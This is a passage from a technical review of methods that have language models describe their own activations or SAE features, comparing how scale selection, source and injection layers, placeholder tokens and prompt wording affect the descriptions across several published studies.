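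Failures are easier to spot with the prompt that has the model repeat the placeholder four times. When that prompt fails, the model usually outputs a blank or the word "repeat", probably copied from the instruction. In a complete failure, the model gives the same output at most scales and disconnected tokens at the rest. Changing the prompt rarely turns a failure into a success, though. The repeat prompt tends to give slightly higher self-similarity, but the self-similarity curves for the two prompts are often similar.

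### Low entropy does not mean much information

Kharlapenko and colleagues give a theoretical argument for entropy in an appendix. They call it highly speculative and say it proved weak in their preliminary experiments. It is still worth working through because it shows exactly what is wrong with the tempting idea that a confident answer is an informative one.

Let F be a feature drawn at random from some set, and let T be the first word of the model's description. The mutual information between them is

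I(F;T) = H(T) − H(T|F)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the first word when the inserted feature is unknown. H(T|F) is the average uncertainty that remains once the feature is known. If the model describes the features, knowing the feature should make the word more predictable, so the information is positive. It is zero if the model ignores the vector. First-token entropy measures H(T|F) for one feature at a time, and the argument is that lower values suggest more information.

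This holds only if H(T) stays the same, and H(T) can change with the scale as well. Suppose there are four equally likely features, each with its own fitting first word. The model might behave in any of these ways:

| First word of the description | H(T) | H(T) once the feature is known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fitting word, always | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| The fitting word 70% of the time, each of the others 10% | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |
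| Any of the four words at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| The same word for every feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A wrong word, but a different one for each feature | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |

A model that always writes the same word has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, but its output conveys nothing about the feature. Ranking by entropy alone would place it above the model that writes the fitting word 70% of the time.

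In Kharlapenko and colleagues' measurements, entropy is lowest at scale 0 for some features. At that scale, the placeholder holds a vector of zeros whichever feature the researcher meant to describe, so the answer can't carry any information about the feature. Entropy rises at high scales in Gemma 2B, but this may not hold for other models, because Watkins found that GPT-J's filler at high scales can be as predictable as the answers at scale 0.

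Looking only at the first token makes this harder, because many definitions begin with "a". A model can assign the same probability to "a" whether it is about to write "a garden vegetable" or "a word or phrase".

Even the true mutual information would not show that a description is correct, as the last row of the table illustrates. If a model always gives each feature its own wrong word, its descriptions carry as much information about the features as correct ones would. The specific but wrong descriptions at low scales could be consistent errors like these.

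A better estimate of the information is possible. At a given scale, the researcher could average the first-word probabilities over many features and measure how far each feature's distribution departs from that average. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(f) = Σ p(t|f) log₂ [p(t|f) / p(t)]

The mean of D(f) over the features equals I(F;T). D(f) is zero for every feature at scale 0, as it should be, and also for a model that always writes the same word.

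Kharlapenko and colleagues tried something close to this. They used cross-entropy to compare the first-word distribution with the one an average token embedding produces, and found that the result mostly behaved like plain entropy and wasn't particularly useful. This may be because the cross-entropy of a distribution p relative to a reference q equals the entropy of p plus the divergence of p from q. In that form, the metric still includes the entropy it was meant to improve on, and that entropy could easily hide the divergence.

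They also tried to strengthen the feature's influence on the answer with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. They ran the model once with the feature and once with a neutral vector, the normalised mean of the word embeddings, and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. This did not significantly improve performance, and guidance strengths above 2 made it worse.

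#### Comparing the answer with a target or a baseline

Kharlapenko and colleagues liken their entropy measure to the surprisal measure used by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, but the two can give opposite results. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to know how early in its layers a model settles on the next token. They inserted a middle-layer activation into a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, to get the model to name the token the activation represents. They compared its answer with the token the model actually predicts at its last layer. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability given to that token.

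Suppose the right token is "Paris", and the model gives 97% to "London" and 1% each to "Paris" and two other tokens. The entropy is only 0.24 bits because nearly all the probability is on one token, but the surprisal is 6.6 bits because "Paris" got only 1%. Surprisal reveals the mistake, but it can be calculated only because the experiment has a known target. An SAE feature has no correct first word, so surprisal can't be used to choose its scale.

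Chen and colleagues' relevancy score measures how much inserting the vector raises the probability of each word in a description. It can be computed without knowing the right answer, and it is zero if the model ignores the vector, however confident the model is. Chen and colleagues use the score to highlight words in a finished description, but a researcher could adapt it to choose a scale by picking the one at which the description's words gain the most probability.

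That rule's weakness would be its baseline. Without the inserted vector, the prompt asks about an ordinary token such as "X", and the model may well answer that it is a letter of the alphabet. Overwriting "X" with any vector, even a random one, removes that answer and changes the probabilities, so a high score could mean only that the placeholder's original content is gone. The divergence above avoids this problem by comparing the answer with the answers for other inserted vectors.

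### Choosing the scale by what the output contains

The signals described so far don't use anything the model writes after its first word. The alternative is to read the output from every scale and keep the one that makes the most sense. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) automates this with a language model as grader.

They study models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as risky financial advice. For each of the first five token positions, they subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the difference over 10,000 unrelated texts. To interpret each average, they insert it at the same layer of the fine-tuned model, replacing the activation at the final "?" of a prompt such as `man → man 1135 → 1135 hello → hello ?`. The output is a list of tokens ranked by their predicted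 probability of coming next, rather than a sentence.

The choice of scale then works as follows:

1. Set the vector's length to the average activation norm at that layer, leaving out the first three tokens of each text, whose norms are often unnaturally high.
2. Multiply it by 30 factors: every tenth from 0.5 to 2, then 3, 4, 5 and 10, then every twentieth from 20 to 200.
3. Run three prompts with different example tokens, and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three.
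4. Show the grader, gpt-5-mini, the lists from ten factors at a time, and have it pick the factor with the largest set of semantically coherent tokens.
5. Have the grader choose among the winners of the three batches.

The three prompts are there because the example tokens strongly influenced the results and tended to turn up in the lists themselves.

The method can work well. For a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". But different graders often choose different factors. Minder and colleagues repeated the selection with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on most of their models. None of the three graders consistently chose higher or lower factors, but the correlations between their choices were only 0.46 to 0.65. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement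 no better than chance, was 0.55. Minder and colleagues suspect their instruction was too loose and leave a more precise protocol to future work. They accept the noise because the later stages of their analysis still gave clear results.

In those later stages, Minder and colleagues test whether the tokens are right. A second grader, which is told what the model was fine-tuned on, marks each token as relevant or irrelevant. The activation differences produced many more relevant tokens than ordinary average activations did, regardless of which of three models did the grading. This supports the method as a whole on models whose training is known. The coherence grader is not given this information, and a user with an unfamiliar model would have to rely on its choice alone.

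Coherence is weak evidence that a list is correct, because a language model's top candidates tend to be related whatever produced them. If the model is predicting an animal, its list will contain several animals even if the inserted vector has nothing to do with animals. Selecting for coherence removes lists that are plainly noise, but it can't distinguish a coherent list on the right subject from one on the wrong subject. Preferring the largest set of related candidates may also favour broad themes over a narrow, correct meaning.

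The coherence test is even weaker for full descriptions, since nearly every sentence a model writes is coherent. "A small hill or mound of earth" would pass. Minder and colleagues also use coherence to choose the steering strength, by searching for the largest value at which at least eight of ten generated texts still make sense. Applied to self-interpretation, that search would overshoot the useful range, because the filler at high scales is good English.

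Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, select by meaning instead of coherence. They wanted to describe what a single MLP block adds to the residual stream, which almost never gave a sensible description when inserted at its natural length. Their hypothesis was that these additions are too weak for the model to interpret, so they multiply them by an amplifier, with values from 1 to 15. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the addition at layer 5 produced these descriptions:

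| Amplifier | Description |
|---|---|
| 3 | Chemical compound |
| 9 | Rock band |
| 12 | Band from California |

Amplification also helped with some whole activations. The model described the layer 4 activation for the last token of "Alexander the Great" as Barack Obama. With an amplifier of 3, it described an ancient Greek king. Without amplification, it didn't give a correct answer until layer 6. The amplifier that worked varied from case to case, and was 15 for an MLP output from "Saturday Night Live".

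Jacobi and Niv's software automatically chooses the amplifier whose description gets the best similarity score from MiniLM, a small model that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings have a high cosine similarity. In their experiments, they counted a score of at least 0.3 as a success, a threshold they set from experience. They don't specify which text they compare the description with, but it has to be one that already carries the expected meaning, such as the source prompt or a reference description of the band.

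That makes the rule hard to use when the meaning is unknown. Comparing outputs with a reference description requires knowing the answer in advance. If the source prompt is used instead, the rule favors descriptions that restate it and would rule out a correct description of something the model had inferred but the text never mentioned. An SAE direction has no source prompt. Jacobi and Niv list a better way of choosing the amplifier as future work. Their examples also show how much the choice depends on already knowing the answer. A reader who knew only that the source text mentioned chili peppers might have stopped at "chemical compound".

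## Where the vector is taken from and where it is inserted

Every self-interpretation experiment involves choosing a source layer, which determines what the vector contains, and an injection layer, which determines how much of the describing model can process it. Published experiments often change both at once, so it is hard to tell which choice affected the description.

In the Diana experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each activation at the layer it came from, so the source layer and the injection layer had both changed by the time the description identified Diana herself at layer 6. The source layer probably explains nearly all of the improvement. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so inserting the vector later left only slightly fewer layers to process it, and losing layers shouldn't improve a description. Their fact-extraction scores don't show which injection layer worked, because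 a correct answer from any of them counted.

Chen and colleagues always inserted the vector at the same layer, so the spread of scores in their test on text-based games reflects only the layer the vector was taken from.

### What early and late insertion allow

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a researcher takes a vector after the 19th. These are four places to insert it:

| Insertion point | Layers left to process the vector | Layers that have already processed the placeholder | Layers the vector goes through a second time |
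|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 32 | 0 | 19 |
| After layer 2 | 30 | 2 | 17 |
| After layer 19 | 13 | 19 | 0 |
| After layer 32 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The first column matters because the model writes its description at later tokens, which get information from the placeholder only through attention. A vector inserted at the embedding can reach those tokens through 32 attention layers. After the last layer there are none left, so a vector inserted there can change only the model's prediction at the placeholder, which is what the logit lens shows, and not the description.

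When the vector is inserted at a late layer, the placeholder's own meaning can still reach the answer. Replacing the placeholder's activation with the vector doesn't remove what later tokens have already copied from it at earlier layers.

Early insertion has a different drawback, shown in the third column. A vector from layer 19 already contains the output of the first 19 layers. If it is inserted at the embedding, those layers process it again, although they normally receive much less processed input. Inserting the vector at its source layer avoids this, but a vector from deep in the model then has few layers left to turn it into words. Early insertion leaves nearly the whole model to do that, provided that the first layers don't distort the vector.

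### After the first layer or after the second

In the most direct comparison of injection layers, Karvonen and colleagues inserted vectors after either the first or the second layer, which they number 0 and 1. LatentQA, a 2024 method that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about inserted activations, had worked best with the first. Karvonen and colleagues expected the second to suit their training better because they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They thought these matrices might handle the vector more easily if they inserted it further from the embedding.

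Karvonen and colleagues found that the training loss for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B was about the same whether they inserted the vector after the first or second layer. For Llama-3.3-70B, the loss was roughly 10% lower with insertion after the second layer. They then tested only the Llama model on three tasks, where insertion after the first layer scored 1% to 11% lower. The largest gap was on a task where the model had to reveal a hidden instruction it received in encoded form. They chose the second layer for all their open models but noted that the difference may not matter for some of them.

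The number of remaining layers can't explain the Llama result, because the two options leave 79 and 78 of the model's 80 layers. If the difference is real, it must come from what the first two layers do to the placeholder or the vector. The test didn't include insertion at middle or late layers.

The injection layer also interacts with the insertion method. When Karvonen and colleagues trained with replacement, the activations arriving at the placeholder grew to about 20 times their normal length with insertion after the first layer, and about 100,000 times with insertion after the second. The larger growth occurred in all three model families, and the paper doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is that training does little to limit the length of an activation that the next step will overwrite. Methods that don't train the model can't have this problem, because its weights never change.

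For Claude Haiku 3.5, Karvonen and colleagues did the replacement at layer 0 instead. Haiku was 35% accurate at naming facts about invented people that it had learned through fine-tuning, compared with about 14% for the open models. But they also trained all of Haiku's weights instead of using LoRA, took activations from a single middle layer and used a different prompt format. They suggest that the gap may come from these training differences or from how Haiku had absorbed the facts, so it is not evidence that layer 0 is a better place to insert the vector.

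*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that on Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the token embedding with a fixed-length vector, as natural language autoencoders do, performed significantly worse than norm-matched addition after the second layer. The paper says this was not a formal ablation, which would change only one setting at a time. The two methods differed in the layer, in whether the vector was added or used as a replacement, and in how its length was set, so any of these could be responsible.

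The paper's hypothesis is that a vector from the middle of the model resembles what the third layer normally receives much more than what the first layer does. The residual stream at the start of the model has a very low cosine similarity with its values elsewhere, whereas after the first layer the similarity stays fairly stable from one layer to the next.

Low similarity across the first layer may also indicate a problem with scale. If the first layer's addition is at right angles to the embedding, a cosine of 0.1 means the addition is about ten times as long as the embedding. The addition might also swamp a foreign vector inserted at the length of a normal embedding. A vector 50 times that length would come out of the first layer almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.98, if the addition stayed the same length. Embedding insertion could therefore fail because the vector is too short, not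 because the position is unsuitable. Finding out which is the cause requires trying a range of scales at both layers, and the paper doesn't give the lengths used in the unsuccessful runs.

Another comparison gave the opposite result. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, retrained LatentQA and activation oracles on the same questions and answers. Their LatentQA overwrites the placeholder at the first layer, and their activation oracle adds a normalised vector at the second. LatentQA scored higher on both models, with 0.475 against 0.423 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.516 against 0.496 on Mistral-Small-24B. This makes a general advantage for the second layer doubtful, but it doesn't establish that the first is better, because the insertion method and the learning rate also differed. Neither comparison shows which layer is better for an untrained method, because in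 both cases the describing model had learned to work with the injection layer it was given.

### Source layers in trained verbalizers

The evidence on source layers is better, partly because researchers can change the source layer without changing the describing prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trained separate verbalizers on activations from different layers of the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. The researchers tested them on AObench, their collection of tasks such as finding a secret word or predicting whether the model is about to revise its reasoning. Layer 22, about 62% of the way through the model, gave the best single-layer result and scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, the midpoint.

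That gain is small compared with the original recipe's score of 0.244, adjusted for chance, and the 0.066 gained by replacing one of its training datasets. Supplying five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, raised the score by 0.05, with the largest improvement on tasks that compare a fine-tuned model with its original. But five layers also supply five vectors per token position, so some of the benefit may come simply from having more input. The same paper found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied when the extra activations came from more token positions.

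How much the source layer matters also depends on the task. Karvonen and colleagues trained on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% depth. On yes-or-no classification, such as whether a headline is about sports, accuracy was similar at all three depths and at 33% and 66%, which were not used in training. On the harder task of extracting secrets, activations from 50% depth gave better results than those from 75%.

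The best depth to take the vector from does not carry over reliably between models of the same family. Pepper and colleagues trained one adapter for each of four Qwen-2.5 models on activations for about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, taken from the middle half of the layers. They measured recall@1, the share of topics for which a search using the model's description returns the right topic first. The best source layer was between 63% and 73% of the way through the 7B, 14B and 72B models, but in the 32B model it was layer 24 of 64, or 38%.

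The choice of layer changes the ranking of the models. At each model's best layer, the 14B model reached 39.9% and the 32B model 32.3%, but when Pepper and colleagues averaged over the middle half of the layers, performance rose steadily with model size. They suggest that the 32B model forms the relevant representations earlier and uses its additional layers to prepare its output. They also point out that the 14B and 32B models have vectors of the same width, so the larger model's adapter had no additional capacity. A rule of thumb such as "use 65% depth" would have been far from the 32B model's best layer.

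### Untrained and trained methods on the same activations

Zhao and colleagues ran the widest comparison of source layers across methods. They took the activation at the last token of 1,560 short texts, from six layers of each model, and asked one question about each text's gist and one about a detail. A judge model scored each answer against the original text, and they rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. They chose the source layer for each method using separate validation texts.

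The paper's own method, AVPO, trains a reader to reconstruct the text from its activation, then trains the reader further on pairs of better and worse reconstructions. A separate model answers the questions using only the reconstruction. In the table, all methods use the model under study as the reader, and layers in both models are numbered from zero.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: best layer (of 0–31) | Score | Mistral-Small-24B: best layer (of 0–39) | Score |
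|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, adapted | 21 | 0.027 | 4 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE, adapted | 27 | 0.120 | 19 | 0.044 |
| Activation oracle | 27 | 0.423 | 19 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 27 | 0.475 | 39 | 0.516 |
| AVPO | 31 | 0.608 | 39 | 0.587 |

The first two rows show the two untrained methods. For Patchscopes, the best layer is about two-thirds of the way through Llama but near the start of Mistral. This difference doesn't mean much, because the scores are so low that a handful of lucky answers could decide which layer scores best. A method would score 0.017, for example, if it got 17 answers in every 1,000 completely right and the rest completely wrong. Patchscopes gave an answer about 99% of the time on both models, and nearly all of those answers were wrong, so the low scores aren't due to failing to answer.

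These two rows are also not a fair test of the original methods. Zhao and colleagues adapted both to their question-answering format and inserted every vector at block 1. Their version of Patchscopes asks the question directly, without the worked examples in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' prompt. Their version of SelfIE keeps the five copies of the vector but replaces the request for a summary. They describe choosing the source layer on validation data but don't mention searching over scales or injection layers. Since untrained methods are sensitive to scale, a better scale might have raised the scores and changed which layer worked best.

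The adapted versions use the same activations, questions and injection block, and differ mainly in whether the model receives one copy of the vector or five. Yet the best source layer moves from 21 to 27 in Llama and from 4 to 19 in Mistral. Even allowing for noise at such low scores, the best layer depends on the whole procedure and not just the model.

The trained methods score much higher, and their results support the same conclusion. All of them do badly on activations from early layers. Activation oracles do best at intermediate layers and get worse at Llama's last layer, while LatentQA holds steady or continues to improve in later layers.

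The effect of layer also depends on the kind of text. Emotional content was recoverable from fairly early layers, and later ones added little. News and scientific text gained the most from later layers, and Wikipedia text was among the hardest to recover at every layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that coarse emotional information is available early, while specific facts depend on deeper representations. They took the vector from the last token, which probably contributes to the pattern. Attention has to carry a name or date from earlier in the text to that position, and little of this can happen in the first few layers. The fact might already be easy to read at the token where it appeared.

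### One adapter for every source layer

If activations from different layers represented meaning in very different ways, each source layer would need its own adapter. Pepper and colleagues tested this with SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one adapter per layer and one shared adapter on the features from all layers. The shared adapter receives no information about which layer a vector came from.

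| Method | Hit rate | Features with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.0% | 70.2% |
| One adapter per layer | 64.7% | 89.2% |
| One adapter for all layers | 65.7% | 89.4% |

The single adapter did slightly better, and the difference in hit rate is statistically significant. The figures are too high to compare with hit rates elsewhere, because Pepper and colleagues used a protocol here that takes less compute. They tried four scales with one generated text each and counted a feature as a hit if any of the four texts activated it. All three rows used this protocol, so they can reasonably be compared with one another.

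Pepper and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that directions keep much the same meaning from layer to layer, so the model can interpret them without knowing their source. The other involves the adapter's form,

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b is a learned vector that the adapter adds to every input. The vector b may act as a general instruction that steers the model towards writing good descriptions, and such an instruction would be useful whatever the source layer.

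The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the adapters' form limits what it can show about the first. Both the single adapter and the layer-specific ones can rescale and shift a vector, but they can't convert one layer's directions into another's. The comparison therefore tests whether α and b need to differ between layers, not whether a layer-specific conversion of directions would help. The single adapter also had far more training examples because it learned from every layer's features, which could have offset a small loss from ignoring the source layer.

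The Qwen experiment used a more flexible adapter, f(h) = Wh + b, whose matrix W can rearrange directions. A single adapter handled all the layers in the middle half of each model. Pepper and colleagues regard this as definitive confirmation that the result extends beyond simple adapters. It does show that one adapter can serve many layers, but they trained no layer-specific versions for comparison, so the effect of sharing on performance is unknown.

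In the Llama results, many vectors from deeper in the model evidently remain readable when inserted at the embedding. Pepper and colleagues inserted all their vectors there, and the untrained method still produced at least one hit for 70% of features under the lenient protocol. The same vectors might have been more readable if inserted after the second layer.

### When a source layer yields nothing

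Failure at a particular source layer could mean that the vector lacks the information or that the describing model can't extract it. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' verbalizers did much worse on activations from 0% and 10% depth, likely both because early layers contain less information relevant to the task and because the verbalizers had never seen such activations in training, according to the paper. How much each cause contributed can't be determined from the drop in accuracy alone.

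Comparing different readers on the same vectors can help show whether a low score comes from the reader or the layer. Zhao and colleagues' reader scored 0.458 on activations from Llama's last layer before the second stage of training, and 0.608 after four rounds of it. The activations were identical, so the lower score had understated what a reader could recover from them. A reader built on Qwen3-4B, a smaller, separate model, improved from 0.389 to 0.624 on the same layer. Some of these gains may come from better guessing about familiar kinds of text, but the vectors can't have gained information. Activation oracles also decline at Llama's last layer, but AVPO did best there, so their decline doesn't mean the layer has lost its content.

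Zhao and colleagues found that after one round of the second training stage, the Llama reader became noticeably worse at recovering details of Wikipedia texts from the last layer. About 13% of its outputs had degenerated into repetition, and these accounted for around 70% of the decline. On its own, a plot of accuracy by layer could be misread as evidence that the model discards factual details just before its output.

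A sweep over source layers therefore shows which layers one procedure can read with its injection layer, scale, prompt and token position. A true and specific answer that the model could not have guessed without the vector is good evidence that the vector carries relevant information. A null result at one layer is not evidence that the information is absent, though it is more informative if the same procedure reads similar facts from that layer and a trained probe or another reader also fails there. Even then, the information may be at a different token or in a form that none of those methods can use.

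## How the wording of the prompt and the placeholder shape the answer

An interpretation prompt can include a question, one or more copies of a placeholder token, and a prefill. In the definition template from *Self-explaining SAE features*, the question is `What is the meaning of the word "X"?` and the prefill is `The meaning of the word "X" is "`, so the placeholder appears twice. The question, the prefill, the choice of placeholder and the number of copies all affect the answer, even when the inserted vector carries no usable information.

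### What the template supplies by itself

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) use an example to show how much of an answer can come from the question. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the phrase "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and copied its activations after layer 15. They then asked about the currency in five wordings, and in two more that suggested a wrong answer. A verbalizer fine-tuned with the LatentQA method received the activations of every token in the phrase, while the untrained Patchscopes method received only those of the last token.

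| Wording of the question | Trained verbalizer's answer | Untrained method's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The official currency of x | New Zealand fifty-cent coin | UAE dirham |
| The monetary unit of x | New Zealand dollar | a peso, then the US dollar |
| The legal tender of x | New Zealand fifty-cent coin | a quiz question about attractive designs |
| The national currency of x | fifty-cent coin | Philippine peso |
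| What is the official currency? x | New Zealand dollar | Dominican peso |
| The same question, with a tentative wrong suggestion | New Zealand dollar, "not the Forint" | something about currencies in Saudi Arabia |
| The same question, with a firm wrong suggestion | shekel | CFA franc |

Six of the seven untrained answers concern currencies, and none mentions New Zealand. A question about an official currency is enough to make a language model name one, so the answer "Philippine peso" need not mean that the activation had anything to do with the Philippines.

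Open questions have the same problem. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the question was how an assistant would express itself, and the right answer was that it would be creative and use metaphors from art and design. The untrained method answered that the assistant would use text-to-speech, natural language processing and machine learning. That answer fits assistants in general, so the model could have written it without the vector.

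The question can also shape a trained verbalizer's answer. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama's activations and asked it for a country of origin. The source text was about a battalion giving up Pho Lai, but the model answered that a new species of butterfly comes from Australia. The question led it to name a country, and the rest of the answer was wrong.

The prefill steers the model towards a definition and also makes it harder to decline, since "I don't know" would barely be grammatical after the opening quotation mark. When Li and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models about invented people in plain text, with no injected activations, the models often refused or made conversation. A prefill suppresses such replies. This makes the output tidier, but it also removes a sign that the model has nothing to report.

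Adding examples to the prompt can supply even more of the answer. A commenter on *Self-explaining SAE features* took between five and ten texts that strongly activate the "compile" feature in Gemma 2B, put the placeholder wherever the feature was active, and asked the model what the placeholder meant. The commenter reported that it named "compile" every time, at all scales from 10 to 100. The word never appeared in the prompt, but one of the texts was about trying to do something to a "MIB", a kind of file used in network management, and a language model might guess the missing verb from a few such sentences. Getting the same answer at every scale also suggests that the vector may have contributed little to it. The commenter didn't report a run with the same texts and no vector, which would have shown whether the texts were enough on their own.

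### How the placeholder's original token leaks into the answer

The placeholder token can affect the answer only if the vector goes in after the embedding. *Self-explaining SAE features* usually does this, replacing an ordinary "X" with the vector at layer 2. By then, later tokens in the prompt have copied some of the content of "X". The same happens to each word of the answer as the model writes it, because the word attends to the original "X" in the layers before the insertion point and can attend to the inserted vector only in later layers.

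A researcher could measure this leakage by inserting the same vector at the same layer with several different placeholder tokens and comparing the model's predictions. Since only the placeholder changes, any difference must come from it. If the vector replaces the placeholder's embedding, the predictions should be the same.

The closest thing to this test is an informal trial by the same commenter. They noticed that descriptions of Gemma features drifted towards letters and characters at high scales, and suspected that the model was reading the placeholder "X" as a letter. They cut the prompt down to little more than the placeholder and a question mark, then replaced "X" with Gemma's special token for unknown text. The descriptions of four features seemed much clearer, including those of feature 14054, which activates only on words starting with "Char". For that feature, the commenter estimated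 that the new placeholder made the model output the exact token about 80% of the time.

The commenter posted six descriptions of this feature for each version of the prompt, three at each of two scales. The letters "char" appear somewhere in:

- three of the six from the original template
- two of the six from the short prompt with "X"
- five of the six from the short prompt with the unknown token

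In these examples, the benefit came from the new placeholder, not the shorter prompt, though this is one person's reading of a few samples. The meanings also remained inconsistent. With the new placeholder, the model described "char" as an informal word for a charming or odd person, as a quantity of something, and as a sheet of felt.

"Char" is also a poor feature for showing that "X" leaks as a letter, because programmers use "char" for a data type that holds a single character. One description from the short prompt with "X" gives the most common meaning of "char" as a single letter of the alphabet, which could be leakage or a fair reading of the vector.

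The commenter later found that inserting the vector at an earlier layer made the descriptions clearer and more direct. Less leakage could explain this, since fewer layers would have processed the original token, but so could having more layers left to process the vector. The unknown token isn't neutral either, because it has its own embedding and a model may have learned to associate it with garbled or missing text.

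### One placeholder or several

The definition template has two placeholders, and *SelfIE* has five in a row. Repeating the vector increases the attention it can attract. Suppose a later token gives a single placeholder a share w of its attention. If n identical copies all get the same attention score before the shares are computed, their combined share is

w_n = n · w / (1 + (n − 1) · w)

With w = 5%, five copies receive about 21% of the attention and fifty receive about 72%. These figures are approximate because real copies sit at different positions and won't have exactly equal scores. Adding a copy attracts more attention in the next block, but increasing the vector's scale under replacement does not, because that block normalises its input.

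*Building Better Activation Oracles* gives a related argument for stronger injection, suggesting that language models tend to give tokens roughly similar weight and are not adapted to a single token carrying a whole explanation. If so, repeating the vector might also help. At a later layer, however, this would repeat any leakage, since each copy overwrites another ordinary token.

There is little evidence on how many copies of the placeholder to use. Chen and colleagues' ablations vary the injection layer and model size, but not the number of copies. In Zhao and colleagues' adapted versions, five copies scored higher than one, though both did badly. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also ran the two untrained methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, as baselines. On Qwen3-4B, their ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, were almost level at 0.064 and 0.065. These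 scores are too low to show much about the value of extra copies, and the two methods differ in other ways.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* also tested the number of inserted vectors directly, but with a trained adapter that turns one activation into several different vectors. The results, again as word overlap with the reference answers, were:

| Inserted vectors | Adapter parameters | Overlap (F1) |
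|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 million | 0.265 |
| 16 | 163 million | 0.259 |
| 64 | 540 million | 0.260 |
| 128 | 1,044 million | 0.250 |

Adding more vectors did not steadily improve the results, and the largest number did worst, perhaps because such a large adapter is harder to train. The test started at eight vectors, so it can't show whether five are better than one. The commenter on the Gemma features repeated the placeholder 10 to 50 times before the word "Explain" and found that, at high scales, the descriptions were vaguer than with two copies.

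### Definition prompts and repeat prompts ask different questions

For the "Char" feature, the definition template in *Self-explaining SAE features* sometimes produced "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and at other times something beautiful, pleasant or charming. A reader could not tell from either description that the feature responds to a string of letters.

The template that has the model repeat "X" four times prefills the answer with a numbered list containing the first three repetitions and the start of the fourth. With this prompt, the model recovered the token itself, at least to some extent.

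The two templates produce different descriptions because one prompts the model for a word's meaning and the other for its spelling. A feature for "Char" has no single meaning, so the definition template leads the model to define some word that fits the letters. The resulting description depends on the vector but would score badly as an account of the feature, because texts a model wrote about gifts, for example, would activate the feature only when they included a word such as "charity".

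For the "compile" feature, both kinds of answer are useful. The token describes the feature's strongest activations, and the broader meaning helps explain the weaker ones on synonyms. Disagreement between templates can therefore be informative. If the definitions contradict one another but the words they define are spelled similarly, as "charity" and "charming" are, the feature may represent letters rather than a concept.

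The templates differ in format as well as in the question. The repeat prompt has four placeholders where the definition prompt has two, and its list sets up a pattern that a model can continue by copying. A model that succeeds with the repeat prompt can turn the vector back into a token, but it may not be able to explain the vector.

Neither template suits every feature. Asking for the meaning of a "word" assumes that the feature represents one, but *Self-explaining SAE features* includes features for pairs of names, opposites and repeated words. For the name-pair feature, the commenter's short prompt produced descriptions of relationships, while the prompt with activating texts did not work, although it had worked well on "compile".

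An ordinary activation can represent a topic, a speaker and an expected next word at once, so it may take several questions to describe, and two different answers about it can both be true. Pepper and colleagues propose training adapters on varied questions, so that the question selects which aspect the model describes, but they haven't tested this.

### How much rewording changes accuracy

Li and colleagues measured the effect of wording on six tasks, such as naming a country's currency, the country a food comes from or the company behind a product. They used Claude 4 Sonnet to write four rewordings of the original question for each task. An answer counted as correct if the expected word appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens. The experiment used only source layer 15.

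Averaged over all tasks and rewordings, accuracy fell by 0.044 for the trained verbalizer and 0.014 for the untrained method, but the untrained method's drop was larger relative to its original accuracy. The trained verbalizer's original accuracy at this layer averages 0.61, so it fell by about 7%. The untrained method's original accuracy averages between 0.10 and 0.12, depending on which of the paper's two sets of layer-15 results is the baseline, so it fell by roughly 12% to 15%.

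Some individual changes were far larger. One rewording reduced performance on naming a food's country by "as much as 60%". This must be a relative fall, because accuracy on that task started at only 0.30 for the trained verbalizer and about 0.10 for the untrained method. For the trained verbalizer, a 60% fall would mean going from 0.30 to 0.12. Six tasks and four rewordings make 24 combinations, so a fall of that size in one of them would lower the overall average by less than 0.01. A small average change therefore doesn't rule out a large fall on one task.

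The rewording responsible was "The birthplace of x". The paper gives the original wording as "The birthplace of origin for x" in one place and "The country of origin for x" in another, and the second matches its sample outputs. If the second is correct, the rewording no longer specifies a country. A model could then correctly name Valencia as the birthplace of paella and be marked wrong because the expected answer is Spain. "Legal tender" causes a similar problem in the coin example, since a fifty-cent coin is legal tender but not a currency. Part of the measured sensitivity may come from rewordings that changed the question.

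Misleading suggestions caused more errors, especially in the trained verbalizer. Li and colleagues added a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same task to the question, worded either tentatively ("I think ... but I'm not sure") or firmly ("must be"). In the coin example, the trained verbalizer rejected the suggestion of the forint but accepted the shekel. It was more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about a common subject, such as the United States, than about a less common one, such as Ukraine. The untrained method was usually wrong with or without a suggestion.

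These prompts also turn the original phrase into a full question, so the fairest baseline is the question without the suggestion. Even so, the coin example shows that an answer can come from what the researcher wrote, so a description that confirms a leading question is poor evidence that the activation contains the suggested idea.

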